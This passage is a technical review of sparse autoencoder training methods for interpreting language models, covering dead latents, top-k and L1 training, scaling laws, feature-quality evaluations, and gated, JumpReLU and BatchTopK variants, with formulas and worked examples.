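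Suppose latent 3 in the example is dead and its encoder row is (0, 0, 0.2), which gives it a score of 0.2. The error is (0, 0, 1), the dead latent reconstructs (0, 0, 0.2) of it, and the auxiliary loss is 0.64 before weighting. The gradient of this loss raises the latent's score on similar inputs. Eventually the missing feature may be strong enough in some input to put the latent in the top two, and from then on the latent learns from the main loss. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an implementation in which the auxiliary loss treats $e$ as a constant, so its gradient reaches only the dead latents and doesn't push the live ones to make errors that are easier to model.

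With neither remedy, up to 90% of latents died in a 2-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-2 small with k = 32. With both, 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the language models and the autoencoder widths differ. In the smaller tests, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike when either remedy was used, which also supports the conclusion that the remedies reduce dead latents.

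The remedies, not the top-k rule, kept the number of dead latents low. Gao and colleagues also used remedies on their L1-trained autoencoders (resampling on GPT-2 small, a gradually rising penalty on GPT-4), and those autoencoders had no more dead latents than the top-k ones. So dead latents can't explain why the L1-trained autoencoders reconstructed worse.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, tested the auxiliary loss by training otherwise identical autoencoders with and without it. They had 9,216 latents and were trained on vectors that a Gemini model produces to represent whole texts. The auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% at k = 64, and from 14.1% to 2.0% at k = 128. Raising k to 256 without the auxiliary loss lowered the share to 4.1%, as one would expect if latents die because they are never among the k most active.

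### Where the auxiliary loss fails

The remedies work much less well on some networks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with identical settings on many models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

They traced the difference to the average activation vector, μ. A latent with encoder row $w$ has the score

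$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

when the biases are zero. The first term is the same for every input. If μ is long compared with the variation around it, this constant decides everything. Latents that point along μ take all k places on every input, and latents that point away from μ have negative scores on every input. Simon and colleagues call the ratio of the two lengths γ, and it was about 15 in AlphaFold3 and below 1 in GPT-2. For large γ they derived an approximate formula for the share of latents that are dead before training even starts:

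$$P(\mathrm{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k$ is the value above which a fraction $k/n$ of a normal distribution lies, and $C$ is about 4.26 when checking 100,000 inputs. With k = 64, 8,192 latents and γ = 15, the formula gives 98%. On AlphaFold3, they measured 98% at the start of training and under 5% after subtracting μ from the activations.

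The auxiliary loss can't fully repair this. It passes the dead latents' scores through a ReLU, so a latent whose scores are all negative contributes nothing and still gets no gradient. Such a latent revives only when $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ has slowly learned μ. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss, but almost none when $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ started at the centre of the activations. OpenAI's recipe already initialized $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ this way, which may partly explain why it worked so well. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU in the auxiliary loss with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values rather than zeroing them. A small artificial test confirmed that gradients then reach the latents with negative scores, but it didn't test whether those latents learn anything useful.

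Experiments on ESM3 provide direct evidence that preventing dead latents yields more features as well as more accurate reconstruction. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent detected with good precision and recall. An autoencoder with 2,048 latents detected 61 of them without centring and 100 with it. One with 8,192 latents detected only 73 without centring.

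Dead latents are still a problem when k is very small. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that dead latents increased in two later variants of the top-k method when only about 15 latents were active per input, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents fired occasionally, but so rarely that they counted as dead.

### The refinement test for shrinkage

Removing the L1 penalty should prevent shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues tested whether it did. They ran an input through a trained autoencoder, then held the decoder and the set of active latents fixed. They adjusted the values of those latents, keeping them positive, to minimize reconstruction error. If training has shrunk the activations, the adjusted values will tend to be higher than the encoder's.

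In the ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the activation values rose on average. In the top-k autoencoders, they moved up about as much as down, and by smaller amounts. So top-k activations aren't systematically too weak, and they measure more accurately how strongly a latent's direction is present.

The encoder's scores aren't exact, however, and refining them noticeably reduced the error of both kinds of autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey had in effect described the reason in 2013, when they derived their method as a shortcut for an older algorithm that first picks k directions and then solves for their best strengths. The refinement test restores that second step. Without it, an autoencoder uses the encoder's scores directly as the strengths, and overlap between the active directions distorts them.

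After refinement, the L1-trained autoencoders were still worse than the top-k ones, so shrinkage explains only part of the gap. The rest must come from the decoder directions or from which latents are active on a given input. This is more interesting for interpretability than the shrinkage result because it means that top-k training, unlike Wright and Sharkey's rescaling, can change what the latents respond to. The changed latents aren't necessarily clearer, so Gao and colleagues tested feature quality separately.

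Training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and applying the top-k rule only afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity, which is further evidence against the penalty.

### The scaling law

Because k is fixed in advance, OpenAI could vary width and sparsity separately and measure how the error depends on each. For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

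$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k\ln k + \beta_n\ln n + \gamma\ln k\,\ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta\ln k)$$

with α = −0.50, $\beta_k$ = 0.26, $\beta_n$ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (This α and γ have nothing to do with the auxiliary weight or the outlier ratio above.) $L$ is the reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the mean. The first term shrinks as the width $n$ grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$ at all, and is called the irreducible term.

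For a million latents, ln n is 13.82. With k = 32, ln k is 3.47, and the first exponent comes to

$$-0.50 + 0.90 - 0.23 - 2.01 = -1.84$$

so the first term is about 0.158. The second is exp(−1.32 − 0.29), or 0.199. The same calculation for k = 128 gives the right-hand column:

| n = 1,000,000 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Term that falls with width | 0.158 | 0.101 |
| Irreducible term | 0.199 | 0.177 |
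| Total error | 0.357 | 0.278 |
| Irreducible share of the total | 56% | 64% |

More than half of the error is irreducible in both cases. Using ten times as many latents at k = 32 would lower the total error only from 0.36 to 0.31, a smaller reduction than raising k to 128 at the original width would give. Extra width also helps more when k is larger, since doubling it cuts the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128.

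Wider autoencoders also need more training tokens. On GPT-4, the number needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Training the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence would have taken too much compute, so OpenAI left it out of the series. The law also holds only while k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends had begun to break down by k = 512.

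The irreducible term surprised Gao and colleagues, since an autoencoder with enough latents can copy anything. They included it because the formula fitted much worse without it. It is best read as error that hardly falls over the widths anyone can train, not as a proven limit. They guessed that activations mix more and less structured components. In a test on random noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on real GPT-2 activations, so the error from a noisy component would look almost constant.

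Curvature is another possible cause. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, point out that OpenAI fitted its law at a single layer of GPT-4. They fitted similar curves to 844 public autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the benefit of extra width varied greatly between layers. These autoencoders used JumpReLU, which replaces the top-k rule with a learned threshold for each latent. At the same relative depth as OpenAI's layer, the width exponent was within about 0.03 of OpenAI's value.

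To look for a cause, they trained top-k autoencoders with k = 32 on 150 artificial datasets whose points lay on surfaces of known dimension and curvature. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces, some error remained even at the largest width tried, 4,096 latents, and curvature was the best predictor of its size. This makes sense because a sum of a few fixed directions can match a curved surface only approximately, one nearly flat patch at a time. The evidence from real models is thinner because only six layers had autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate the irreducible term, though in both models it was higher in the more curved layers.

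A falling error is harder to interpret if features are curved or have several dimensions, because a wider autoencoder could be covering one curved feature with more latents instead of finding new features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) built a mathematical model of how autoencoders divide their latents among such features, to study whether this could lead them to miss other structure.

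### Overfitting to k, and Multi-TopK

One can train an autoencoder with one value of k and then use it with another, k′. Ideally the latents would form a progressive code, in which the strongest few give a rough reconstruction and each further latent improves it. Gao and colleagues found that this holds only up to about the k used in training. The error keeps falling for k′ slightly above k, but then gets substantially worse. (The damage to the language model's predictions was milder.)

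They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. The latents just below the cut-off usually have positive scores, but training only tunes the top k to add up to the input. Any extra latents add directions that weren't trained to fit with the others. Makhzani and Frey had seen a milder effect of using more than k units in 2013, when their classifiers did slightly better with the extra units. On digits, they trained with k = 25 and gave the classifier the 75 largest.

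The remedy is to train with two values of k at once. For each input the autoencoder makes one reconstruction from the top k latents and another from the top 4k, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}$$

With k = 32, for example, the second reconstruction uses 128 latents. Gao and colleagues called this Multi-TopK and found that these two terms were enough to give a progressive code at every k′ they tried. The error at k is slightly higher than with ordinary top-k training. The loss also gives gradients to latents ranked between k and 4k, which would otherwise receive none.

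Multi-TopK also allows a fixed threshold to replace the fixed number of latents after training, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. Switching to a threshold after ordinary top-k training increased the error whenever the average number of active latents was above the trained k, but with Multi-TopK the two ways of choosing latents gave nearly the same error.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) extends the idea by training a single autoencoder for use with any number of active latents up to 128. Throughout that range, it reconstructed at least as well as separate top-k autoencoders trained at k = 32, 64 and 128, so the small loss of accuracy in Multi-TopK seems avoidable.

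## The features that top-k training found

Gao and colleagues tested the quality of their autoencoders in four ways. They measured how well the language model predicted text from the reconstruction, whether single latents matched known properties, whether short token patterns could describe when a latent fires, and how narrowly removing a latent affected the output. Only some of these tests compare top-k autoencoders with L1-trained ones. The rest compare top-k autoencoders with one another, so they show the effects of width and k but not the effect of the top-k rule.

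### Two scores for one autoencoder

Gao and colleagues found that, with 131,072 latents and equal L0 (the number of active latents), reconstructions from top-k autoencoders raised GPT-2 small's loss less than those from L1-trained ones. Top-k's lower reconstruction error explains only part of this difference. Among autoencoders with 128 active latents and equal reconstruction error, the top-k ones still raised the loss less, so more of their error was in information GPT-2 doesn't use. Runs on GPT-4 gave the same result, though the team had less confidence in them.

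The 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 can recover 98.2% of the loss and still leave GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on 10% of the compute, because language models improve slowly as training compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 has a loss of 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the residual stream set to zero. Recovering 98.2% of that gap of 10 leaves 0.18, so the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute might have the same loss.

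The compute figure is more informative because it compares the damaged model with working language models. But two models with equal loss can have different abilities, and the damaged GPT-4 may have lost some that a smaller model would have learned. Neither score can be compared with one from an L1-trained autoencoder of this size, so neither measures what the top-k rule contributed. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which accompanied the paper, suggests that a full map of such a model's concepts may need billions or trillions of latents.

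### Probes for known properties

The 61 classification tasks include telling good product reviews from bad ones, recognising the language of a text, and judging whether a named person is alive. For each task, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to every latent in turn and kept the best result:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\ln\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

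Here $y$ is the right answer (1 or 0), σ turns any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's two adjustable numbers. In this test, $z_i$ is the latent's score before the top-k rule or ReLU. Lower results are better, and a probe that always gave a probability of 0.5 would get 0.693.

Top-k autoencoders generally did better than L1-trained ones at similar sparsity. Both did much better than the raw channels of the residual stream, which are the individual numbers in its vector. Among top-k autoencoders for GPT-2 small, those with more latents did better. This is partly expected, because only the best probe is kept and a wider autoencoder has more probes to choose from. Raising k improved results at first and then worsened them, with the best results at k between 64 and 128.

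On GPT-4, the results improved during training, although the autoencoder never saw the labels, and they beat the raw channels' 0.600. Anthropic, reviewing the paper in its June 2024 notes, called the improvement during training rather modest and doubted that all of these properties should exist as single features. Gao and colleagues themselves described the measure as quite noisy and wanted more and better tasks.

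The probes measure how well the encoder's directions line up with known properties, not whether a latent fires. A latent could have the best score for French text and still never be among the k largest on any French sentence.

### Explanations made of token patterns

To test precision as well as recall, Gao and colleagues needed explanations that took little compute to check on a lot of text. They adapted Neuron to Graph, which describes a latent with n-grams, or short sequences of tokens. It starts with a text on which the latent fires and finds the shortest ending of that text that still makes the latent fire at half strength or more. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding, and any token whose replacement makes no difference becomes a wildcard. They built each explanation from up to 16 randomly chosen firings and measured recall on another 16.

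Explanations for top-k latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of explanations for latents from L1-trained autoencoders with the same width and similar L0. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher for top-k.

Explanations generally worked best for autoencoders with many latents and few active at once (a small k). One exception, with only 2,048 latents and k = 512, scored well because many of its latents fired on so much text that almost any pattern would describe them.

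Gao and colleagues acknowledged that n-grams can express only very simple patterns. A latent that responds to a theme across several sentences would score badly even if it responded to nothing else. Gao and colleagues also replaced every latent's activation with the value its explanation predicted and ran GPT-2 small on the result. This explained more of the model than bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) could, though bigrams are a weak baseline. Wider and sparser autoencoders did better here too, but this test didn't include L1-trained autoencoders for comparison.

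### The effect of removing a latent

If a latent stands for one property, removing it should change the model's predictions for some tokens and leave most others alone. Gao and colleagues set each active latent in GPT-2 small to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in the model's output score for every token in its vocabulary, at that position and later ones, 16 in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't alter the predictions. For the resulting list of $N$ changes, $v$, they computed

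$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

which is roughly the share of scores that the removal affects. With four scores, the changes (3, 0, 0, 0) give 25%, and (1, −1, 1, −1) give 100%.

Latents had much narrower effects than raw channels. They scored 10–14%, while channels scored about 60%, close to the 64% expected of random changes. But 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens at each position. Effects narrowed as k rose, until the trend reversed at k = 512. Gao and colleagues did not run this test on L1-trained autoencoders, so the results can't show an advantage for top-k training.

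A latent's effect may be narrow and still not match its description. The evidence that effects do match is encouraging but anecdotal. One latent fired on text inside quotation marks and made closing quotation marks more likely. Forcing a profanity latent to negative values made GPT-2 swear much less, although it still copied some profanity from the prompt.

| Test | Top-k compared with L1-trained | Greater width | Larger k |
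|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the reconstruction | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Probes on 61 tasks | Generally better | Better | Better, then worse |
| N-gram explanations | Higher recall, slightly lower precision | Better | Worse |
| Narrowness of effects | Not compared | Generally better | Better, then worse |

No single k is best on every test.

### Purer latents or hidden responses

Gao and colleagues' explanation for the n-gram result is that the top-k rule in effect sets small activations to zero, which removes spurious firings. Weak activations are often the hardest to interpret. The Arabic latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, fired mostly on non-Arabic text when it was barely active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early work found latents most interpretable at their strongest activations.

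But zeroing weak activations can improve these scores without changing what a latent detects. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens, and its explanation picks out 50 tokens, of which 45 are among the 100. Precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.45. A cut-off then removes the 40 weakest firings, only four of which fit the explanation, and leaves the latent's direction unchanged. The latent still fires on 60 tokens, and 41 of them fit. Precision falls to 0.82, or 0.91 times its earlier value, and recall rises to 0.68, or 1.5 times its earlier value. OpenAI found roughly this pattern.

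Two autoencoders with the same width and L0 have the same total number of firings, so the top-k rule can't have reduced that total, but it may have redistributed the firings among latents. In Anthropic's June 2024 test, an L1-trained autoencoder with an L0 of 38 had 13 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens. Top-k autoencoders had 54 at k = 20 and 261 at k = 50. If a few very active latents account for a larger share of the firings, the typical latent fires less often, and the average explanation could improve for that reason alone. At k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable.

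An experiment on ordinary neurons separates the two possibilities more clearly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had one language model describe a latent or neuron and another use the description to pick out the texts on which it fires. When they kept only the k most active neurons on each token, the neurons' scores rose, although their directions had not changed. Hiding weak responses is therefore enough to raise an interpretability score. But the neurons still scored well below sparse autoencoder latents, so this effect doesn't fully explain why autoencoders beat neurons.

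Anthropic's blind test of latents had a similar result. The team rated 100 latents without knowing which training method had produced them, and found no discernible difference between the methods in how consistently latents responded to one pattern. The raters saw only strong and medium activations, because weak ones look different enough under top-k and gated training to reveal the method. Anthropic's automatic scores for a top-k autoencoder with k = 20 matched those for an L1-trained one with far worse reconstruction and fewer active latents, but Anthropic cautioned that the automatic task may be easier when there are fewer weak activations. Top-k training therefore improved reconstruction without making the latents less clear, which the tanh penalty had failed to do. Any gain in clarity was confined to weak activations or too small for this test to detect.

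Top-k did not stand out among the newer methods either. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that human raters and a language model both found little difference between the latents of top-k, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders.

The probe results are the best evidence that top-k training also changes what latents detect. The probes use each latent's score before the cut-off, so zeroing weak activations can't have helped directly, and top-k still did better. However, the latents matched known properties better, which doesn't show that they were purer. A more direct test would zero an L1-trained autoencoder's weak activations until its L0 matched a top-k autoencoder's, then compare explanations. Gao and colleagues applied the top-k rule to trained ReLU autoencoders, but reported only the reconstruction error.

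Some weak activations are also correct, and removing them makes a latent less complete. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that when a new latent becomes active under the top-k rule, another must switch off. For example, a shovel can be yellow, but if all k places are full, a latent for yellow can fire only by displacing another, which may be the one for shovels. A latent in a top-k autoencoder may therefore be inactive only because k others had higher scores.

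The top-k rule also leaves many spurious firings in place, because a weak activation survives whenever it is among the k largest. In autoencoders for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent that took a value near 14.7 on the first token of a text and much smaller, uninterpretable values elsewhere. It fired on about 30% of tokens. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens can account for only about one in twenty of its firings.

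Most latents for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations. For GPT-4, however, Gao and colleagues judged that a large fraction of the random activations were not yet adequately monosemantic, and hoped that more latents and longer training would help. OpenAI added that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. The 64-token texts may also have been too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

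### A replication with known features

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the comparison of top-k and L1 training on artificial data, using a toy network that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, using three seeds per setting. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some decoder direction was at least 0.90. Identical and exactly opposite directions both score 1 on this measure.

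| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| Top-k, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| Top-k, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

At about four active latents, top-k training recovered every feature with every seed and had lower error than L1 training. Bal repeated OpenAI's refinement test at this sparsity and confirmed the shrinkage result. The refined activations were on average 22.5% higher than the L1-trained autoencoder's original activations, but almost the same as the top-k autoencoder's.

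With more active latents, both methods reconstructed the activations more accurately but recovered fewer features. Raising k from 4 to 13 cut the error to about a thirtieth, but the share of recovered features (which Bal calls precision) fell from 1.00 to 0.11. An average input contained only 1.6 of the 32 features, so 13 latents were far more than necessary. They also outnumbered the eight dimensions, which lets an autoencoder reconstruct the input almost exactly using directions that match no feature. Top-k was therefore clearly better at recovering features only when k was small.

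The 0.11 figure may not be stable. Bal later retrained the k = 13 autoencoder with settings that make each run repeatable, and it recovered 18 of the 22 features instead of two or three. Bal attributes the change to training having reached different weights. This change is far larger than the spread among the original three seeds, so the collapse at k = 13 may depend on details of training as well as on k.

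Bal also tested whether the matching latents had any causal effect. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the closest decoder direction, presented inputs that contained only that feature, and set the latent to zero. At k = 4, this changed the output for the matching feature a median of 169 times as much as it changed the others on average. At k = 13, the median effect was zero, because 17 of the 22 latents fired on none of the 500 test inputs. Only one of these 17 had passed the recovery test, although the paper's abstract describes them as 77% of the features that passed. The 77% is a share of all 22 features, however poor their closest match. In the retrained version, three of the 18 recovered features had latents that never fired.

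Even at k = 4, two of the 22 latents never fired for their features, although their directions matched almost perfectly. In the retrained version, this happened because the toy network had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The autoencoder learned one latent for each pair. That latent fired for one feature and had a negative score for the other, which the encoder set to zero. The recovery measure ignores sign, so it counted both features as found. A ReLU autoencoder with one latent for such a pair would have the same problem, so it isn't specific to top-k. Bal did not run the causal tests on the L1-trained autoencoders, so the comparison between the two methods relies only on how well the directions match.

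Forcing one of the silent latents to a negative value still produced the feature it had failed to detect, with little effect on other features. Someone could therefore use that latent to steer the network, even though they would miss the feature completely if they used it for monitoring.

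## Flexible limits on active features, 2024 to 2026

Top-k training uses the same number of latents for every input. Many language models put a special marker at the start of each text, and the activation vector there is the same for every text. An autoencoder with k = 32 uses 32 latents on that vector, as many as on a word deep in a technical passage. When an input contains more than k features, the limit removes latents that should be active, as in the yellow shovel example.

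The L1 penalty lets the number of active latents vary, but it causes shrinkage. Three methods from 2024 let the number vary without causing shrinkage.

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into two paths. The gate path determines which latents are active, and the magnitude path estimates their strengths:

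$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{gate}}>0\big]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big)$$

The bracketed part is 1 for each latent with a positive gate score and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists latent by latent.

Two separate encoder matrices would increase the number of parameters by half. Instead, both paths share one direction per latent, and only the scale and the bias differ:

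$$W_{\mathrm{mag},i} = e^{r_i}\,W_{\mathrm{gate},i}$$

This adds two numbers per latent to an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. Fully separate matrices did slightly worse in a test on a one-layer language model.

Writing π for the gate scores, the training loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1+\|x-\hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

A yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, so the L1 penalty acts on the gate scores before they turn into yes or no. The penalty alone would push every score below zero. The last term in the loss prevents this by requiring the positive gate scores to reconstruct the input. A frozen copy of the decoder makes this extra reconstruction, so the weakened gate scores don't affect the real decoder directions. The extra pass increases the compute for each training step by about 50%.

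The earlier example of a single latent with λ = 0.4 shows how this avoids shrinkage. If the feature's true strength is 1, the gate score settles at 0.8, as the activation did under an ordinary L1 penalty. But the gate score only has to be positive for the latent to activate, and no penalty acts on the magnitude path, so the activation is 1. If the true strength is only 0.1, the gate score is −0.1 and the latent stays at zero. Together, the two paths act like a single encoder with a threshold of 0.2, which removes weak interference without shrinking stronger activations.

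To check this on real models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated how much they would have to rescale each autoencoder's reconstructions to minimise the error. Reconstructions from gated autoencoders needed almost no rescaling, but those from L1-trained autoencoders were too short, and the shortfall grew as λ rose.

Gated autoencoders also gave better reconstructions than L1-trained autoencoders on the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, even though the L1-trained ones had 50% more latents to make up for the difference in compute. In many of the places tested, the gated ones recovered the same share of the language model's loss with half as many active latents.

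Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When the team froze an L1-trained autoencoder's directions and retrained only the scale and bias of its magnitudes, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. Gated training must therefore learn better directions, as Gao and colleagues' refinement test suggested for top-k. However, the team acknowledged that deleting the weak activations of L1-trained autoencoders might be a simple way to close some of the gap. These activations count fully towards L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction.

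### JumpReLU autoencoders

With shared weights, a gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such thresholds directly. For a score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$, the activation function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(s)=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } s>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

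and the loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$$

The last factor is the number of active latents, which the L1 penalty only approximates. Each active latent adds λ to the loss regardless of its strength, so shrinking an activation without switching it off doesn't reduce the penalty. With λ = 0.4 and a single feature of strength 1, keeping the latent fully active gives a loss of 0.4, while switching it off gives a loss of 1. The two losses are equal at a strength of √0.4, or about 0.63, which is the ideal threshold.

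The difficulty is that a count has no gradient. If a latent's threshold is 0.50 and its score is 0.80, raising the threshold to 0.51 changes neither the output nor the count. Over millions of inputs, however, some scores lie between 0.50 and 0.51, and the latent switches off for those. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with the threshold, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid s_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

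Here $I_i$ is the increase in squared error from switching latent $i$ off when its score is exactly at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of scores there. Switching the latent off removes a penalty of λ, so training raises the threshold when λ is greater than the average increase in error. In the example, a latent with a score at the threshold of 0.5 reduces the error by 0.25 but adds a penalty of 0.4, so the threshold rises to 0.63.

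Scores almost never equal the threshold exactly, so training estimates the slope from the scores in a narrow window around it:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|s_i(x_n)-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2}\big(I_i(x_n)-\lambda\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs in the batch and ε is the width of the window. In code, this means replacing the derivative of the step with a narrow rectangle, a technique known as a straight-through estimator. A window that is too narrow contains too few scores and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide makes it biased. A width of 0.001 worked well for activations rescaled to a mean square of 1.

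The penalty trains only the thresholds, so reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder directions, as in top-k training. JumpReLU training produced few dead latents without an auxiliary loss.

The team compared JumpReLU, gated and top-k autoencoders with 131,072 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructions consistently raised the language model's loss less than gated ones did, and as much as or slightly less than top-k ones did. The team called JumpReLU a mild improvement overall.

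JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did, and such latents tended to be harder to interpret. These frequent latents made up less than 0.06% of all latents, but they could make up a much larger share of those active on a given token. With L0 below 100, 78 such latents (the number at the 0.06% limit) would supply at least 8 of the active latents on an average token.

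Replacing k with λ also means searching again for a value that gives the desired L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested avoiding this search by penalising the squared relative difference between the number of active latents and a target.

### BatchTopK autoencoders

BatchTopK keeps the direct control of top-k but applies the limit to a whole batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs and set the rest to zero. With two inputs and k = 2, four activations remain:

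| Input | Latent scores | Kept by top-k | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 6, 4, 3 |
| B | 5, 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 5, 2.5 | 5 |

If the decoder directions are at right angles and the scores are the true strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores. That gives 11.25 for top-k and 8.5 for BatchTopK, with four active latents in both cases.

The disadvantage is that the latents active on input B depend on which other inputs are in the batch. If B shared a batch with an input C that scored 2.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, it would have three active latents instead of one. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace batch selection with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over many batches:

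$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X)>0\}\big]$$

The smallest activation kept is 3 in the batch of A and B, and 1 in the batch of B and C, so the threshold is their average, 2. With this threshold, A always has three active latents, B has two and C has one. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder with the same threshold for every latent.

Some later work avoids the single threshold. *MetaSAEs* (2026) fits a threshold for each latent so that it fires as often as it did under batch selection. Otherwise, counts of which latents fire together would depend on the batches. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides a fixed number of active latents per token among the layers of a language model. It needs no threshold because the selection doesn't depend on other tokens.

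Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k between 16 and 64. It generally reconstructed the activations better than top-k and raised the language models' loss less. On GPT-2 small, it also did better than JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but a smaller increase in loss only at k = 16.

The number of active latents varied from one to more than 80, with a peak at the low end from the markers that begin each text. This variation may matter more during training than afterwards. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* reports that switching an already trained BatchTopK autoencoder from a fixed number of latents per input to a fixed threshold raised explained variance by only 0.0013.

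Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, independently proposed nearly the same rule as BatchTopK under the name Mutual Choice. Ayonrinde treats each activation as a match between a token and a latent. Top-k limits the matches per token, while Mutual Choice limits only the total. The paper also proposes Feature Choice, which limits the number of tokens per latent and gives common latents more tokens than rare ones. Ayonrinde reports no dead latents with Feature Choice, even with 34 million latents. But Feature Choice guarantees each latent some activations whether or not its feature is present, so the absence of dead latents doesn't show that all of them are useful.

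### Were the latents easier to interpret?

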